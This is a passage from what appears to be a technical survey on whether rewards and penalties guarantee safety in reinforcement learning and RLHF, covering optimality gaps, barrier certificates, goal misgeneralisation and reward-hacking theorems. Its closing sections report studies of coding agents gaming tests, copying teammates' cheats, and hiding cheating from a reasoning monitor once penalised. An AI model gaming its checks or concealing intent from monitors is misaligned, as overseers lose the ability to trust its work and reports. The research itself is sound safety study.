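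A designer who only needs safety for a fixed period can avoid the dilemma. If a mission lasts 1,000 steps, the designer can give a single undiscounted reward of 1 at the end, only if nothing has failed. The expected reward then equals the probability of a safe mission.

### Enlarging the state

Defenders of the reward hypothesis can answer many of these examples by adding information to the state. If the maintenance robot's state includes whether the other generator is running, an ordinary reward can penalise overloads and blackouts. If the fuel robot's state includes how much fuel the station has, the reward for each delivery can equal the resulting increase in utility. Bowling and colleagues make the same point about risk-sensitive goals and tasks like the two-state example.

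How much the state space grows depends on how much the agent must remember. A reward machine with three states at most triples the number of states, which is usually manageable. Remembering the whole history is usually impractical, because with ten possible observations and four actions there are about 10¹⁶ histories of ten steps. For this reason, Abel and colleagues doubt that rewards based on the whole history are a reasonable target for learning. For a modal task, the state would also have to record what is possible in the current environment, such as which passages are one-way, and the agent may not know this.

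Adding memory to the state does not help when a requirement violates independence or continuity. Expected return is an average over histories, so it cannot express a limit on the average itself. The designer has to change the requirement, for example to a budget for each run, or let the reward change. Strict priority needs a second reward component when the ranking must cover every possible risk.

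Both sides accept these limits and agree that a reward can do a great deal in a known environment. Skalse and Abate point out that a Markov reward can make any single deterministic, memoryless policy optimal. For example, the designer can give a reward of 1 whenever the agent takes the action the policy prescribes, and 0 otherwise. But she can write this reward only if she already knows what the safe policy would do in every state.

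## Whether a trained policy inherits the guarantee of the optimal one

Even when a reward expresses a safety requirement exactly, a trained policy is usually only close to optimal and may still occasionally take an unsafe action. How often it can do so depends on how much return each one loses.

### What a small optimality gap allows

Suppose the designer at the junction sets a failure penalty p above 22, which makes the road the better route, but the trained robot still takes the shortcut with probability x. Its expected return is

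5(1 − x) + (7.2 − 0.1p)x

The best possible return is 5. The robot's optimality gap is therefore x times the difference in value between the two routes:

gap = x(0.1p − 2.2)

If the gap is at most 0.2, the robot takes the shortcut with probability at most 0.2/(0.1p − 2.2):

| Penalty p | Difference in value | Shortcut taken in at most | Falls in at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 0.1 | 100% of runs | 10% of runs |
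| 30 | 0.8 | 25% | 2.5% |
| 100 | 7.8 | 2.6% | 0.26% |
| 1,000 | 97.8 | 0.2% | 0.02% |

The optimal policy is the same in all four rows. A penalty of 23 is enough for the theorem, but at that penalty a robot that always takes the shortcut earns only 0.1 less than the best return. Massiani and colleagues' advice to use the smallest sufficient penalty therefore suits only a designer whose training ends very close to the optimum.

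A similar limit holds over many steps. Let V(s) be the best achievable value of state s, and Q(s, a) the value of taking action a there and acting optimally afterwards. The action then loses V(s) − Q(s, a). If we add up these losses along a run, discounting the later ones, the intermediate values cancel as the potentials did in the shaping proof, and the expected total is exactly the policy's gap. No loss is negative, so if every unsafe action loses at least Δ,

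expected discounted number of unsafe actions ≤ gap/Δ

Because the count is discounted, the limit only weakly constrains unsafe actions late in a run. If the robot reaches the junction after 500 steps and γ is 0.99, its decision there has a weight of 0.0066. With a penalty of 1,000 and a gap of 0.2, it could take the shortcut in 31% of runs instead of 0.2%.

Engineers also seldom know the gap, because measuring it requires knowing the best possible return. Ordinary tests may not reveal the problem. A robot at the limit in the bottom row of the table falls about once in 4,900 runs, so a test of 1,000 runs has an 82% chance of showing no falls. The average reward in such a test is usually slightly above 5, because the few successful crossings of the shortcut earn 8.

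### The price of a larger penalty

The table's case for a huge penalty depends on the gap staying at 0.2. Learned values are never exact, and their errors may grow with the penalty because a larger penalty widens the range they have to cover. If the gap grew in proportion to the penalty, from 0.2 at a penalty of 30 to 6.7 at 1,000, the robot could still take the shortcut in up to 6.8% of runs. Raising the penalty further would never bring that limit below 6.7%.

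Large penalties can also slow learning. Nangue Tasse and colleagues trained agents to cross a slippery grid containing lava and varied the penalty for entering the lava from 0 to 5. The agents learned unsafe policies when the penalty was small and took longer to settle on a policy when it was large.

Sometimes the agent stops doing the task altogether. In Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning*, agents had to remove patterns while avoiding side effects. When the side-effect penalty's weight rose above about 0.35, performance quickly dropped and side effects soon fell almost to zero, with no useful compromise in between. The trade-off was more gradual on a harder task, in which agents had to create patterns.

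The junction shows one way this can happen. Suppose the robot can also stay at its depot for a reward of 0, and that while exploring, it takes the shortcut on 6% of its visits to the junction. With a penalty of 30, the shortcut is worth 4.2 and a visit is worth 0.94 × 5 + 0.06 × 4.2, or about 4.95. With a penalty of 1,000, the shortcut is worth −92.8 and a visit is worth about −0.87, which is less than staying at the depot. An algorithm that learns the value of its own partly random behaviour may therefore keep the robot at the depot, where it gets no more practice at taking the road.

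### A learned penalty against constrained methods

Nangue Tasse and colleagues also compared a penalty with constraints in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks. A simple robot had to reach a goal on a plane without hitting obstacles, which it detected with distance sensors. The researchers made the standard task harder by ending the run at any collision and giving a reward of −1. Otherwise a run lasted up to 1,000 steps.

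The experiment compared four kinds of agent, each trained ten times. The first used a standard algorithm with the reward alone, and the second added a Lagrange multiplier for collisions. The third used constrained policy optimisation, which is designed to keep each update within the cost limit. The fourth used the standard algorithm but replaced the −1 with an estimate of the Minmax penalty, the smallest penalty that makes optimal policies safe whatever the task reward. The second and third had a cost limit of zero.

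The agents with the learned penalty ended training with a far lower failure rate than the other three kinds, whose rates were similarly high. They also had lower returns. The researchers report both measures only as curves, so the direction of the differences is clearer than their size. They attribute the difference in returns to the task reward, which the robot earns by moving towards the goal. The other agents learned to collect this reward quickly on short, risky runs that often ended in a collision.

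This result favours penalties, but the comparison put the constrained methods at a disadvantage by setting the limit to zero. Guarantees for methods with multipliers usually assume that some policy stays strictly below the limit, which is impossible at zero. Nangue Tasse and colleagues can reasonably reply that the usual limits, such as 25, permit many collisions.

They also ran the original version of the task, in which a collision does not end the run, and gave the constrained agents a limit of 25. The agents with the learned penalty had fewer violations during training than the others, but struggled to earn reward while avoiding the obstacles. The Minmax theorem assumes that unsafe states end the run, so it doesn't cover this version.

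### Training with a filter and running without it

*CBF-RL* measures how much an agent trained with a filter depends on it afterwards. In the main task, a point-like robot must cross a square area to a goal without hitting walls or obstacles. The experiment compares agents trained with a barrier term in the reward, with a barrier filter, with both, and with neither. Each was tested in 1,000 random environments, and success meant reaching the goal:

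| Trained with | Success with the filter on | Success with the filter off |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier reward and filter | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Barrier reward only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

When the filter was removed, the agent trained only with a filter did worse than the agent trained with neither safeguard. A collision reduced either agent's reward by 1, but the filter prevented collisions during training. As at the junction, proposing a dangerous action therefore earned the same reward as proposing the corrected one. The agent trained with neither safeguard had collided during training and received the penalty.

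The barrier term fixes this by scoring the action the agent proposes instead of the one it executes. It subtracts reward when the proposed action violates the barrier condition, and also when the filter has to change it. An agent trained with both the filter and the barrier term can therefore learn that a proposal was unsafe without colliding.

Most of the benefit that remained without the filter seems to have come from the barrier term. The difference between 92.7% and 91.9% is small enough to be due to chance. The combination had a clearer advantage under random disturbances to the robot's motion, succeeding 91.7% of the time without the filter, compared with 87.6% for the barrier reward alone. The ordinary reward was also a weak baseline because it subtracted 10 for running out of time but only 1 for a crash.

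*CBF-RL* presents the combined method as a way to remove the need for a filter after training, and a humanoid robot trained with it avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without one. On the navigation task, however, putting the filter back reduced failures from 7.3% to 1.0%, which is a good reason to keep it where a failure would be serious. Oh and colleagues also recommend using the filter in both training and deployment.

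### Violations while the agent learns

Before its first fall, the robot at the junction has earned 8 on every shortcut and 5 on every road, so it prefers the shortcut whether the penalty for falling is 23 or 23,000. On average, it first falls after ten crossings.

The robot will keep falling if it keeps exploring. Many convergence proofs assume that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, which conflicts with a requirement that it never take certain actions. A robot that tries the shortcut in 1% of its runs falls about once in every 1,000 runs throughout training. The penalty can make the final policy safer without making these trials less dangerous.

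A filter can prevent such failures if the designer knows enough to build one. Another approach is to give the agent reason to expect a penalty it has never received. *Golden Handcuffs Make Safer AI Agents* analyses a Bayesian agent, which assigns probabilities to possible environments and updates them as it learns. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent also considers environments where a reward can be as low as −L, where L is large. Once the agent reliably earns high rewards, it has much to lose from an untried plan that might lead to −L.

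The same reasoning applies at the junction. Suppose the robot knows that the road's reward is 5, and believes that the shortcut's reward is 8 with probability 0.99 and −1,000 with probability 0.01. The shortcut's expected reward is then 7.92 − 10 = −2.08, so the robot avoids it even if it has never fallen.

Such an agent would also avoid many harmless new actions. The method therefore hands control to a trusted mentor whenever the agent's predicted value drops below a threshold, and the agent learns from the mentor's exploration. The paper proves that the agent's average performance approaches that of its best mentor, while the mentor explores less and less often. It also proves that, for any sufficiently simple event that a program can check for, the agent's own policy does not cause the event before a mentor has. The guarantee is only as good as the mentors, and practical systems can usually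 only approximate this kind of Bayesian reasoning.

### Policies that pursue a different goal

The optimality gap is an average over training situations, so it may be a poor measure of performance in situations that were rare in training. In goal misgeneralisation, an agent remains competent in new conditions but pursues a goal other than the one its reward specified. *Institutional AI* (2026) summarises several well-known examples, including one from the video game CoinRun, where agents trained on levels with the coin always at the right-hand end. When researchers moved the coin, the agents still avoided obstacles skilfully but ignored the coin and headed for the end of the level.

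In another experiment, agents needed keys to open chests, and there were twice as many chests as keys during training. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agents collected every key, even though only half were useful. The reward was correct in both experiments, but in training the intended goal and a simpler one led to nearly the same behaviour.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that training for a high expected return is vulnerable to goal misgeneralization if situations that distinguish the intended goal from the wrong one are rare enough. A policy that pursues the wrong goal can then still be approximately optimal.

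Suppose the road is on the left at 999 out of 1,000 training junctions and on the right at the other one, and the robot has learned to always turn left. With a penalty of 1,000, it loses 97.8 at the reversed junction and nothing elsewhere, so its average gap is only about 0.1. If it then moves to a town where half the junctions are reversed, it takes the shortcut half the time and falls in 5% of its runs.

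A penalty of 10,000 would raise the gap to about 1, which might be large enough for training to correct the mistake. But if no training junction is reversed, turning left is exactly optimal in training, so no penalty would correct it.

The paper proposes minimising the largest regret, where regret is the policy's optimality gap in a single environment. A robot that always turns left has a regret of 97.8 at a reversed junction, however rare such junctions are. A robot that recognises the road has zero regret in every environment. If training brings the largest regret down to 0.2, the robot takes the shortcut at most 0.2% of the time in either layout. The paper proves that approximately minimising the largest regret protects against goal misgeneralisation in the class of problems it studies. The designer still has to include the reversed layout among the possible environments, even if it is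 rare.

Researchers are also trying to predict which goal an agent will pursue. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes experiments in which agents learn to seek one object, or first one and then another. The researchers then place the agents in new environments containing two objects and count how often the agents choose each. These counts can show an agent's tendencies, but they do not guarantee what it will do in an untested environment.

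### Certifying the policy itself

The main reply to these problems is that engineers can check the policy's safety directly instead of inferring it from the reward. Once training ends, the policy is a fixed function, so they can test it or try to prove it safe even if its optimality gap is large.

A statistical test requires the fewest assumptions about how the policy works. If the robot completes n independent runs without a fall, its rate of falls is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing a rate below 0.02% takes about 15,000 runs without a fall, and showing one below one in a million takes about 3 million. The result applies only to conditions like those in the test. The robot that always turns left would pass any number of runs at junctions where the road is on the left.

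A barrier certificate can cover every state in a model, including states that a test would rarely sample. For a fixed policy, it is a function B of the state with a threshold δ that satisfies three conditions:

- B is at most δ in every starting state.
- B is above δ in every failure state.
- Whenever B is at most δ, it is still at most δ after the policy's next action.

By induction, the system then never fails. (B is low in safe states, whereas the control barrier functions in earlier sections were high there.) Because the policy is fixed, the engineer only has to check the action it would take, not whether some other safe action exists.

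Engineers often use a neural network for B as well, but it must meet the conditions everywhere, not just on average. It must also mark a useful share of states as safe, because a function that marks none can meet all the conditions. These two aims can conflict. In the pole-balancing experiments by Tan and colleagues, limiting the network's output made the barrier conditions hold in more states but reduced the share of sampled states marked as safe from 77% to 48%.

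The usual way to get a formal proof is to train a candidate certificate on sampled states, check it with a solver, and repeat until the check succeeds. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) trains on whole sets of states instead. The method calculates a cautious estimate of everything that could happen from each set, and the training loss measures how far the certificate might violate its conditions. When the loss reaches zero, the certificate is valid and needs no separate check. The method outperformed earlier ones on most of the paper's benchmarks, particularly on systems with many variables.

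The largest systems certified so far have needed extra structure. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, November 2026) certified a network of oscillators with 13,659 state variables and a traffic network with 1,000. Competing methods failed to converge or ran out of memory in such cases. The method needs only a simulator, not equations for the dynamics, but the system must be monotone, meaning that increasing any state variable or input can never make any state variable smaller at the next step. Every state whose values are all equal to or larger than those of an unsafe state must also be unsafe.

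Traffic queues show why this helps. Suppose half the cars in a queue leave each minute, at most 20 arrive, and a queue of more than 60 is a failure. A queue of 40 with 20 arrivals becomes 20 + 20 = 40. A shorter queue or fewer arrivals cannot lead to a longer queue, so this one calculation proves that a queue of at most 40 never exceeds 40 and therefore never fails.

Alavi and colleagues apply the same idea to many variables by dividing the possible states into boxes and checking selected points on their boundaries. Under mild assumptions about the boxes, the number of simulator queries grows in proportion to the number of variables, whereas a grid with ten queue lengths for each of 1,000 roads would have 10¹⁰⁰⁰ points. They also prove that such a system is safe exactly when it has a monotone certificate, so searching only for monotone functions misses no safe system. If their algorithm finishes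 successfully, the certificate is formally valid for the simulated system, but the real one may behave differently.

A trained policy can also destroy the monotonicity that the method relies on. Suppose a traffic light gives green to the longer of two queues. If one queue has 10 cars and the other has 11, the queue of 10 waits and grows. If it had 12 cars instead, it would get green and shrink, so a longer queue now leads to a shorter one a minute later. The roads and the policy together are therefore not monotone, even if the roads alone are. Alavi and colleagues note that any system can be represented within a larger monotone one. However, the larger system may allow behaviour that is impossible in the original, so a safe policy may still fail to get a certificate.

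## What an RLHF objective can guarantee in a language model

A language model is a policy too. Its state is the text so far, each action adds a token (a word or part of one), and the run ends when the response is complete. Adding the same token to the same text always gives the same result. The reward is the difficult part, because nobody can write a formula for a helpful and harmless answer, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) learns the reward from people's judgments.

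### From comparisons to an objective

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual procedure. Engineers first train a language model on examples of good responses, which gives the reference model. The reference model then writes pairs of responses to many prompts, and people choose the better response in each pair. Finally, the engineers fit a reward model, a network that gives each response a score r, so that differences in score predict people's choices:

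P(people prefer A to B) = 1/(1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

If two responses have the same score, people should prefer each half the time. A difference of 2.2 means they prefer the higher-scoring one in 90% of comparisons, and a difference of 5 means 99.3%.

A response's score matters only relative to the scores of other responses to the same prompt. Adding 100 to every score for a prompt changes neither the predicted choices nor the optimal policy, much as potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policy. A higher score therefore shows that people would prefer a response to the alternatives, but not that the response is acceptable.

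Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model π to maximise

expected r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where x is the prompt, y the response and π_ref the reference model. The second term charges the model for departing from the reference model, at a rate set by β. Rafailov and colleagues explain that this keeps the model close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give a reason that would apply even to a perfect reward model. Without the charge, the optimal policy gives the highest-scoring response every time and nothing else.

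### The optimal policy and a bound on unsafe responses

The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) over the model's own responses. Taking the reward inside the logarithm turns the objective for one prompt into

−β × average of log[π(y | x) / (π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β))]

The terms π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) do not generally add up to 1. If we call their sum Z(x) and divide by it, we get a new probability distribution:

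π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The objective is then β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π*). The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the optimal policy is π*. Lambert (2025) also derives this result in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The formula is the same as for the robot with a KL penalty in the section on shaping.

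No finite reward can rule out a response that the reference model can produce, because an exponential is never zero. In the same way, no finite penalty eliminated falls for a robot with an entropy bonus. Language models normally give every token some probability, so this includes harmful responses. Korbak and colleagues point out that a ban needs a different kind of target. To stop a model from ever using curse words, a designer can use a filter instead of a reward, multiplying the reference probabilities by 0 for texts that contain a curse word and by 1 for all others.

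A finite reward can still make unsafe responses rare. For any two responses, the ratio of their optimal probabilities is their ratio under the reference model times exp(difference in reward/β), a formula that *GARDO* (2025) uses to analyse image-generating models. Suppose every unsafe response to a prompt scores at least g less than every safe one. Adding up over all responses gives

odds of an unsafe response ≤ reference odds × exp(−g/β)

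If 1% of the reference model's responses are unsafe, the reference odds are 1/99. With g = 5 and β = 0.5, the exponential is about 0.000045, so at most about 460 responses in a billion are unsafe. But the bound depends on the prompt. If somebody writes a prompt for which 99% of the reference model's responses are unsafe, the reference odds are 99, and the bound on the chance of an unsafe response rises to about 0.45%, even if the reward model still scores every response correctly.

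To lower the odds for that prompt to one in a million, g would have to be about 9.2. Under the preference formula, people would then choose the unsafe response about once in 10,000 comparisons, and measuring such a rare choice directly would take tens of thousands of comparisons. Human judgments are rarely so uniform. Korbak and colleagues cite two RLHF studies in which annotators agreed with each other 68% and 72% of the time. Those figures cover all kinds of comparison, and people may well agree more about safety. But if they preferred the safe response only 90% of the time, g would be 2.2, and the bound would be no better than one in 8,000 even for the prompt with 1% unsafe responses.

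The requirement that every safe response outscore every unsafe one is also hard to meet, because a clumsy but harmless answer may score below a fluent harmful one. A weaker version needs only one group of safe responses, such as refusals, to outscore the unsafe ones by at least g. The ratio of unsafe responses to refusals is then at most the same ratio in the reference model times exp(−g/β). If the reference model refuses 10% of the time and gives an unsafe response 1% of the time, a gap of g = 10β limits unsafe responses to about 4.5 in a million.

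### What a trained model keeps of the bound

The derivation also shows that any other policy π has an optimality gap of β × KL(π ‖ π*). A language model with a small gap must be close to the optimal one, but it can still produce unsafe responses far more often than the optimal model's bound allows. In the first example, the optimal model produces at most 460 unsafe responses per billion, but a model with a gap of 0.1 could produce unsafe responses about 2% of the time.

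That is twice the reference model's own rate. If all safe responses have the same score and all unsafe ones score 5 less, the reference model has a gap of only 0.045 on this prompt before any training. Reducing unsafe responses from 1% to almost zero improves the objective so little that a training run can appear nearly finished before making that reduction. A larger g would help, as a larger failure penalty helped the robot at the junction, but engineers can't choose g directly because it comes from the fitted reward model.

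The bound also applies to only one stage of training. Lambert describes RLHF as part of a longer process that includes training on example responses and reinforcement learning on tasks with automatically checkable answers. A later stage with a different reward has a different optimum. Direct preference optimization, introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, fits the language model directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model. It aims at the same optimal policy, so it has the same bound and the same difference between the optimum and the policy that training produces.

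### Why almost every proxy can be hacked

So far we have assumed that the reward model is correct. In practice it is a proxy for the true reward, which is the reward people would assign if they could judge every response perfectly. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask when a designer can optimise a proxy without any risk of lowering the true reward. They call a proxy hackable if some change of policy raises its expected value while lowering the expected true reward.

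One of their examples is a robot that cleans a house with three rooms, where the true reward is 1 for each room cleaned. The proxy counts the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen. If the robot can only clean a room or leave it, no change that raises the proxy lowers the true reward. That stops being true if the robot can act at random. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time gets an average proxy reward of 0.5 and an average true reward of 1.5. If it switches to cleaning the attic 60% of the time and never cleans the other rooms, the proxy rises to 0.6 while the true reward falls to 0.6.

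Skalse and colleagues prove that a proxy reward can almost always be hacked, meaning that some change of policy raises the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward. Over the set of all policies, including stochastic ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for all policies. For a language model, both expected rewards are weighted sums of the probabilities of its responses. Outside those two cases, some small shift in the probabilities raises one sum and lowers the other, and a model that gives every response some probability can make that shift. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy doesn't help, because that set also allows small shifts in every direction.

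The result therefore covers trained models as well as optimal ones, but it shows only that a harmful change exists, and training may never make that change. Under the definition, a tiny loss of true reward also counts the same as a disaster. Skalse and colleagues call the definition arguably too strict. They still conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable, and recommend validating the resulting policy before deploying it.

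They also state that a useful unhackable proxy always exists when the set of policies is finite. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this theorem by adding a condition on how the policies differ. With two policies, for example, a proxy can only rank them as the true reward does, reverse that ranking or rank them equally. The theorem is of little use for language models because their probabilities vary continuously.

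### A small average error can hide a large loss

A reward model that is nearly right about every response gives a guarantee. If its error never exceeds δ, the policy that is optimal for the reward model loses at most 2δ on the true objective, and g shrinks by at most 2δ. With δ = 1, the bound in the first example weakens from 0.46 to 25 unsafe responses per million.

But engineers can only measure the error on a sample, usually of responses from the reference model. Suppose the true reward of ordinary responses follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the reward model scores all of them correctly. One response in a million is flawed in a way that deceives the reward model, which gives it 10 when it deserves −10. The average error is then 0.00002. A comparison of two random responses involves a flawed one only about twice in a million times, so the reward model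 picks the better response with more than 99.999% accuracy. The optimal policy nevertheless depends heavily on β:

| β | Flawed responses | Average score from the reward model | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1.3% | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.7 | 37% | 4.6 | −2.8 |
| 0.5 | 98.5% | 9.9 | −9.8 |

Lowering β from 2 to 1 improves the true reward, but lowering it further makes the model much worse while its scores keep rising. The reference model produces flawed responses so rarely that a test of 100,000 responses would have a 90% chance of finding none. When β is 0.5, however, the exponential multiplies the probability of those responses by 485 million before normalization.

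*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives a general result by comparing the optimal policy for the proxy with the optimal policy for the true reward. The proxy's effect grows exponentially as the penalty for departing from the reference model falls. Measuring the proxy's accuracy on comparisons does not reveal this danger. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) uses synthetic experiments to test whether accuracy predicts how much true reward a policy loses by training on the proxy, and concludes that accuracy alone can be a poor guide.

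Where engineers look for errors therefore matters as much as how many they find. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) studies how to choose which responses to label accurately before training begins, so that engineers can repair the proxy on a limited budget. Its bound on the loss of true reward applies to any training method that ends at an exponentially reweighted reference model, so it is also a result about optima.

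A trained language model may behave better than one that fully optimized its objective. Reinforcement learning improves a language model using its own responses, and a run that samples 100,000 responses from something close to the reference model will probably never produce a flawed one. Stopping short of the optimum weakened the guarantee for a robot with a correct reward, but it can prevent the failure when the reward model is faulty. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, accordingly lists early stopping and a limit on departure from the reference model among the main remedies. Neither provides a guarantee unless the engineer knows where the reward model's errors are.

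### Heavy-tailed errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a KL penalty can fail even when it keeps a model extremely close to the reference model. The result applies to heavy-tailed rewards, for which the probability of a score above t falls more slowly than any exponential, for example as 1/t³. Extreme scores are then not very rare, so making them slightly more common adds little to the KL penalty.

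Suppose a model raises the probability of scores above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1%. This adds at least 10 to the average score, with a KL divergence of about 0.15. Raising the probability of scores above one million to one in 100,000 instead also adds at least 10, but the divergence falls to 0.0003. With a light tail such as e^(−t), the divergence would be about 10 in both cases. Kwa and colleagues prove that with a heavy tail, the average score can be as high as we like while the divergence is as small as we like. If the true reward is light-tailed, its average stays close to the reference model's, so the enormous scores come almost entirely from scoring errors.

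The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. A model with a maximum response length has finitely many possible responses, so strictly speaking, its rewards can't have a heavy tail. The same trade-off can still hold over the range of scores that occur. A designer can rule the problem out by capping the reward, but this doesn't help in the table's example, where no flawed response scores above 10.

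Kwa and colleagues also prove that the optimal policy's true reward grows without limit as β approaches zero if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward is light-tailed with no upper limit. The table's errors fall on the worst responses, so they are not independent of the true reward and this result doesn't apply. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the same kind of dependence explains experiments in which optimising a reward model eventually lowered the true reward.

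"Catastrophic Goodhart" tests two open reward models for heavy-tailed scores, the larger with seven billion parameters. The larger model's scores looked approximately normal on 16,000 responses from a language model, but its scores for random text were ambiguous. The paper also reports a search for text with unusually high scores. A language model that produced the highest-scoring text from this search in 1% of its responses would have a KL divergence of more than 13 from the original model and gain less than 0.03 in average score. These tests suggest that heavy tails were not a practical problem for these reward models, but both models are small by today's standards, and the search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts.

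### A different charge and a bound for every policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove a bound that doesn't require an optimal policy. They assume that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of c across the reference model's responses. (They call the correlation r.) They replace the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence, χ², which is the average of π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) − 1 over the model's own responses. If we measure both rewards in standard deviations, then

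gain in true reward ≥ (1/c) × [gain in proxy reward − √((1 − c²) × χ²)]

The proof splits the proxy into a part that follows the true reward and a part that is uncorrelated with it. The second part has a standard deviation of √(1 − c²), so a policy can raise its average by at most √(1 − c²) · √χ². Any proxy gain beyond this bound must come from the true reward.

In the flawed-response example, the correlation c is 0.9998. At β = 0.5, the optimal policy's KL divergence is only about 14, but its chi-squared divergence is about 970,000 because it makes the flawed responses nearly a million times more common. The bound therefore allows the true reward to fall by 9.8 standard deviations, and it does fall by that much. Laidlaw and colleagues recommend subtracting a multiple of √χ² from the proxy, with a weight that depends on the correlation and is 0.02 here. If the only change to the reference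 model were to shift a share q of its responses to the flawed ones, its score would rise by 10q, but it would incur a penalty of about 20q.

The bound holds for any trained policy that only gives responses the reference model could give. An engineer can compute the right-hand side from the correlation, the two standard deviations and the divergence, and if it is positive, the true reward has improved. But estimating the correlation requires true rewards for a representative sample, and a sample of ordinary size would miss errors that occur once in a million responses. In the example, the estimated correlation would be exactly 1, and the engineer would wrongly conclude from the bound that the ruined model had improved. The bound also applies only to the average true reward, which can improve even if a few responses are very harmful.

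In an RLHF experiment, Laidlaw and colleagues used a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. The reference model's true reward was 16.4. Training without a penalty lowered it to 9.2, while training with a KL penalty raised it to 16.8 and with a chi-squared penalty to 16.9. The difference between the last two is smaller than the variation between training runs with the KL penalty. The comparison also used the value of β that gave each method the highest true reward, which a designer normally can't observe. The experiment is therefore much better evidence for using a penalty than for choosing chi-squared over KL.

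The choice of penalty may matter more for agents that act over many steps. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty based only on action probabilities can guarantee an improvement in general, because small changes in each action can lead to very different states over time. In a simulation of insulin dosing, policies that chose nearly the same doses as the reference policy still led to dangerous glucose levels. Penalizing changes in how often the patient was in each state worked much better. For a chatbot that gives a single response, the two kinds of penalty are the same.

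### Reward hacking in language models since 2025

Experiments show how often models do the reward hacking that the theorems show is possible. Most of the recent evidence comes from programming, where the reward usually comes from automated tests instead of a model of human preferences. Passing the tests is still a proxy for correct code, so the theorem of Skalse and colleagues applies in the same way.

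Anthropic's November 2025 study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, examined what else a model learns when training rewards such hacks. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) cites it as evidence that reward hacking learned on some tasks can spread to unrelated ones. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) used part of the Anthropic study's design to train four open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, for 500 steps of reinforcement learning on 1,461 programming tasks. The reward came from a grader with known loopholes. The models learned about this weakness either from their instructions or from documents in an earlier stage of training. A strict grader checked the same solutions but never affected the reward. Comparing the two pass rates separates real improvement from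 hacking, which the training reward alone cannot do.

Penalising detected hacks can make later ones harder to detect. Vaid describes a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor read a model's reasoning and detected cheating on programming tasks. When the researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the reward and optimised strongly, the model kept cheating but stopped revealing its intention in its reasoning, because cheating that the monitor missed still earned the full reward.

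*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) tests whether released models attempt hacks when none can succeed. Gui took 20 difficult tasks from three large software projects, removed the existing answers, and ran each model three times per task. The models included Claude Opus 4.8 and several Chinese models. Nearly every model at some point looked for an existing answer instead of working one out, mostly on the hardest tasks. Gui believes the models learned this habit in training environments where answers were available. This is plausible, but the study did not compare models trained with and without such environments.

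Vaid tested how the behaviour depends on circumstances, in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. The agents solved programming problems in which one test was faulty. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test or report the fault, and the instructions forbade writing code just to pass it. Most experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna:

| Situation | Agents that cheated |
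|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| In a team told that code passing the visible tests is accepted, before seeing any teammate's work | 33% |
| Record showed only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| Record showed a teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An AI reviewer had checked a teammate's cheat, and nearly always rejected it | 34% |

The first increase came from the single sentence about acceptance. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and no such sentence. The effect could also carry over to a new problem with an empty record. There, 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen a cheat accepted, compared with 32% of those that had not. The effect largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

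All these models had fixed weights during the experiments. Between the third and fourth rows, the odds of cheating rose nearly 400-fold because of what the agents had read. The odds bound allows such jumps because a prompt can change both the reference odds and the difference in reward. A safety test with one kind of prompt is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave with another kind. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a single faulty test, so the percentages may not hold for other kinds of task.

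The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes cheating that nobody had planted. The agents were working on mathematical proofs, and an automatic checker added every proof it accepted to a shared library. After one agent found a weakness in the checker, false proofs entered the library, where other agents found them.

The models in Vaid's experiments differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw a teammate's accepted cheat, but with 84 trials, its true cheating rate could plausibly be as high as about 3.5%. The ranking of models also may not be stable. Vaid cites another 2026 study, by Hu and colleagues, in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied hacks from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

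## Safety constraints in language model training

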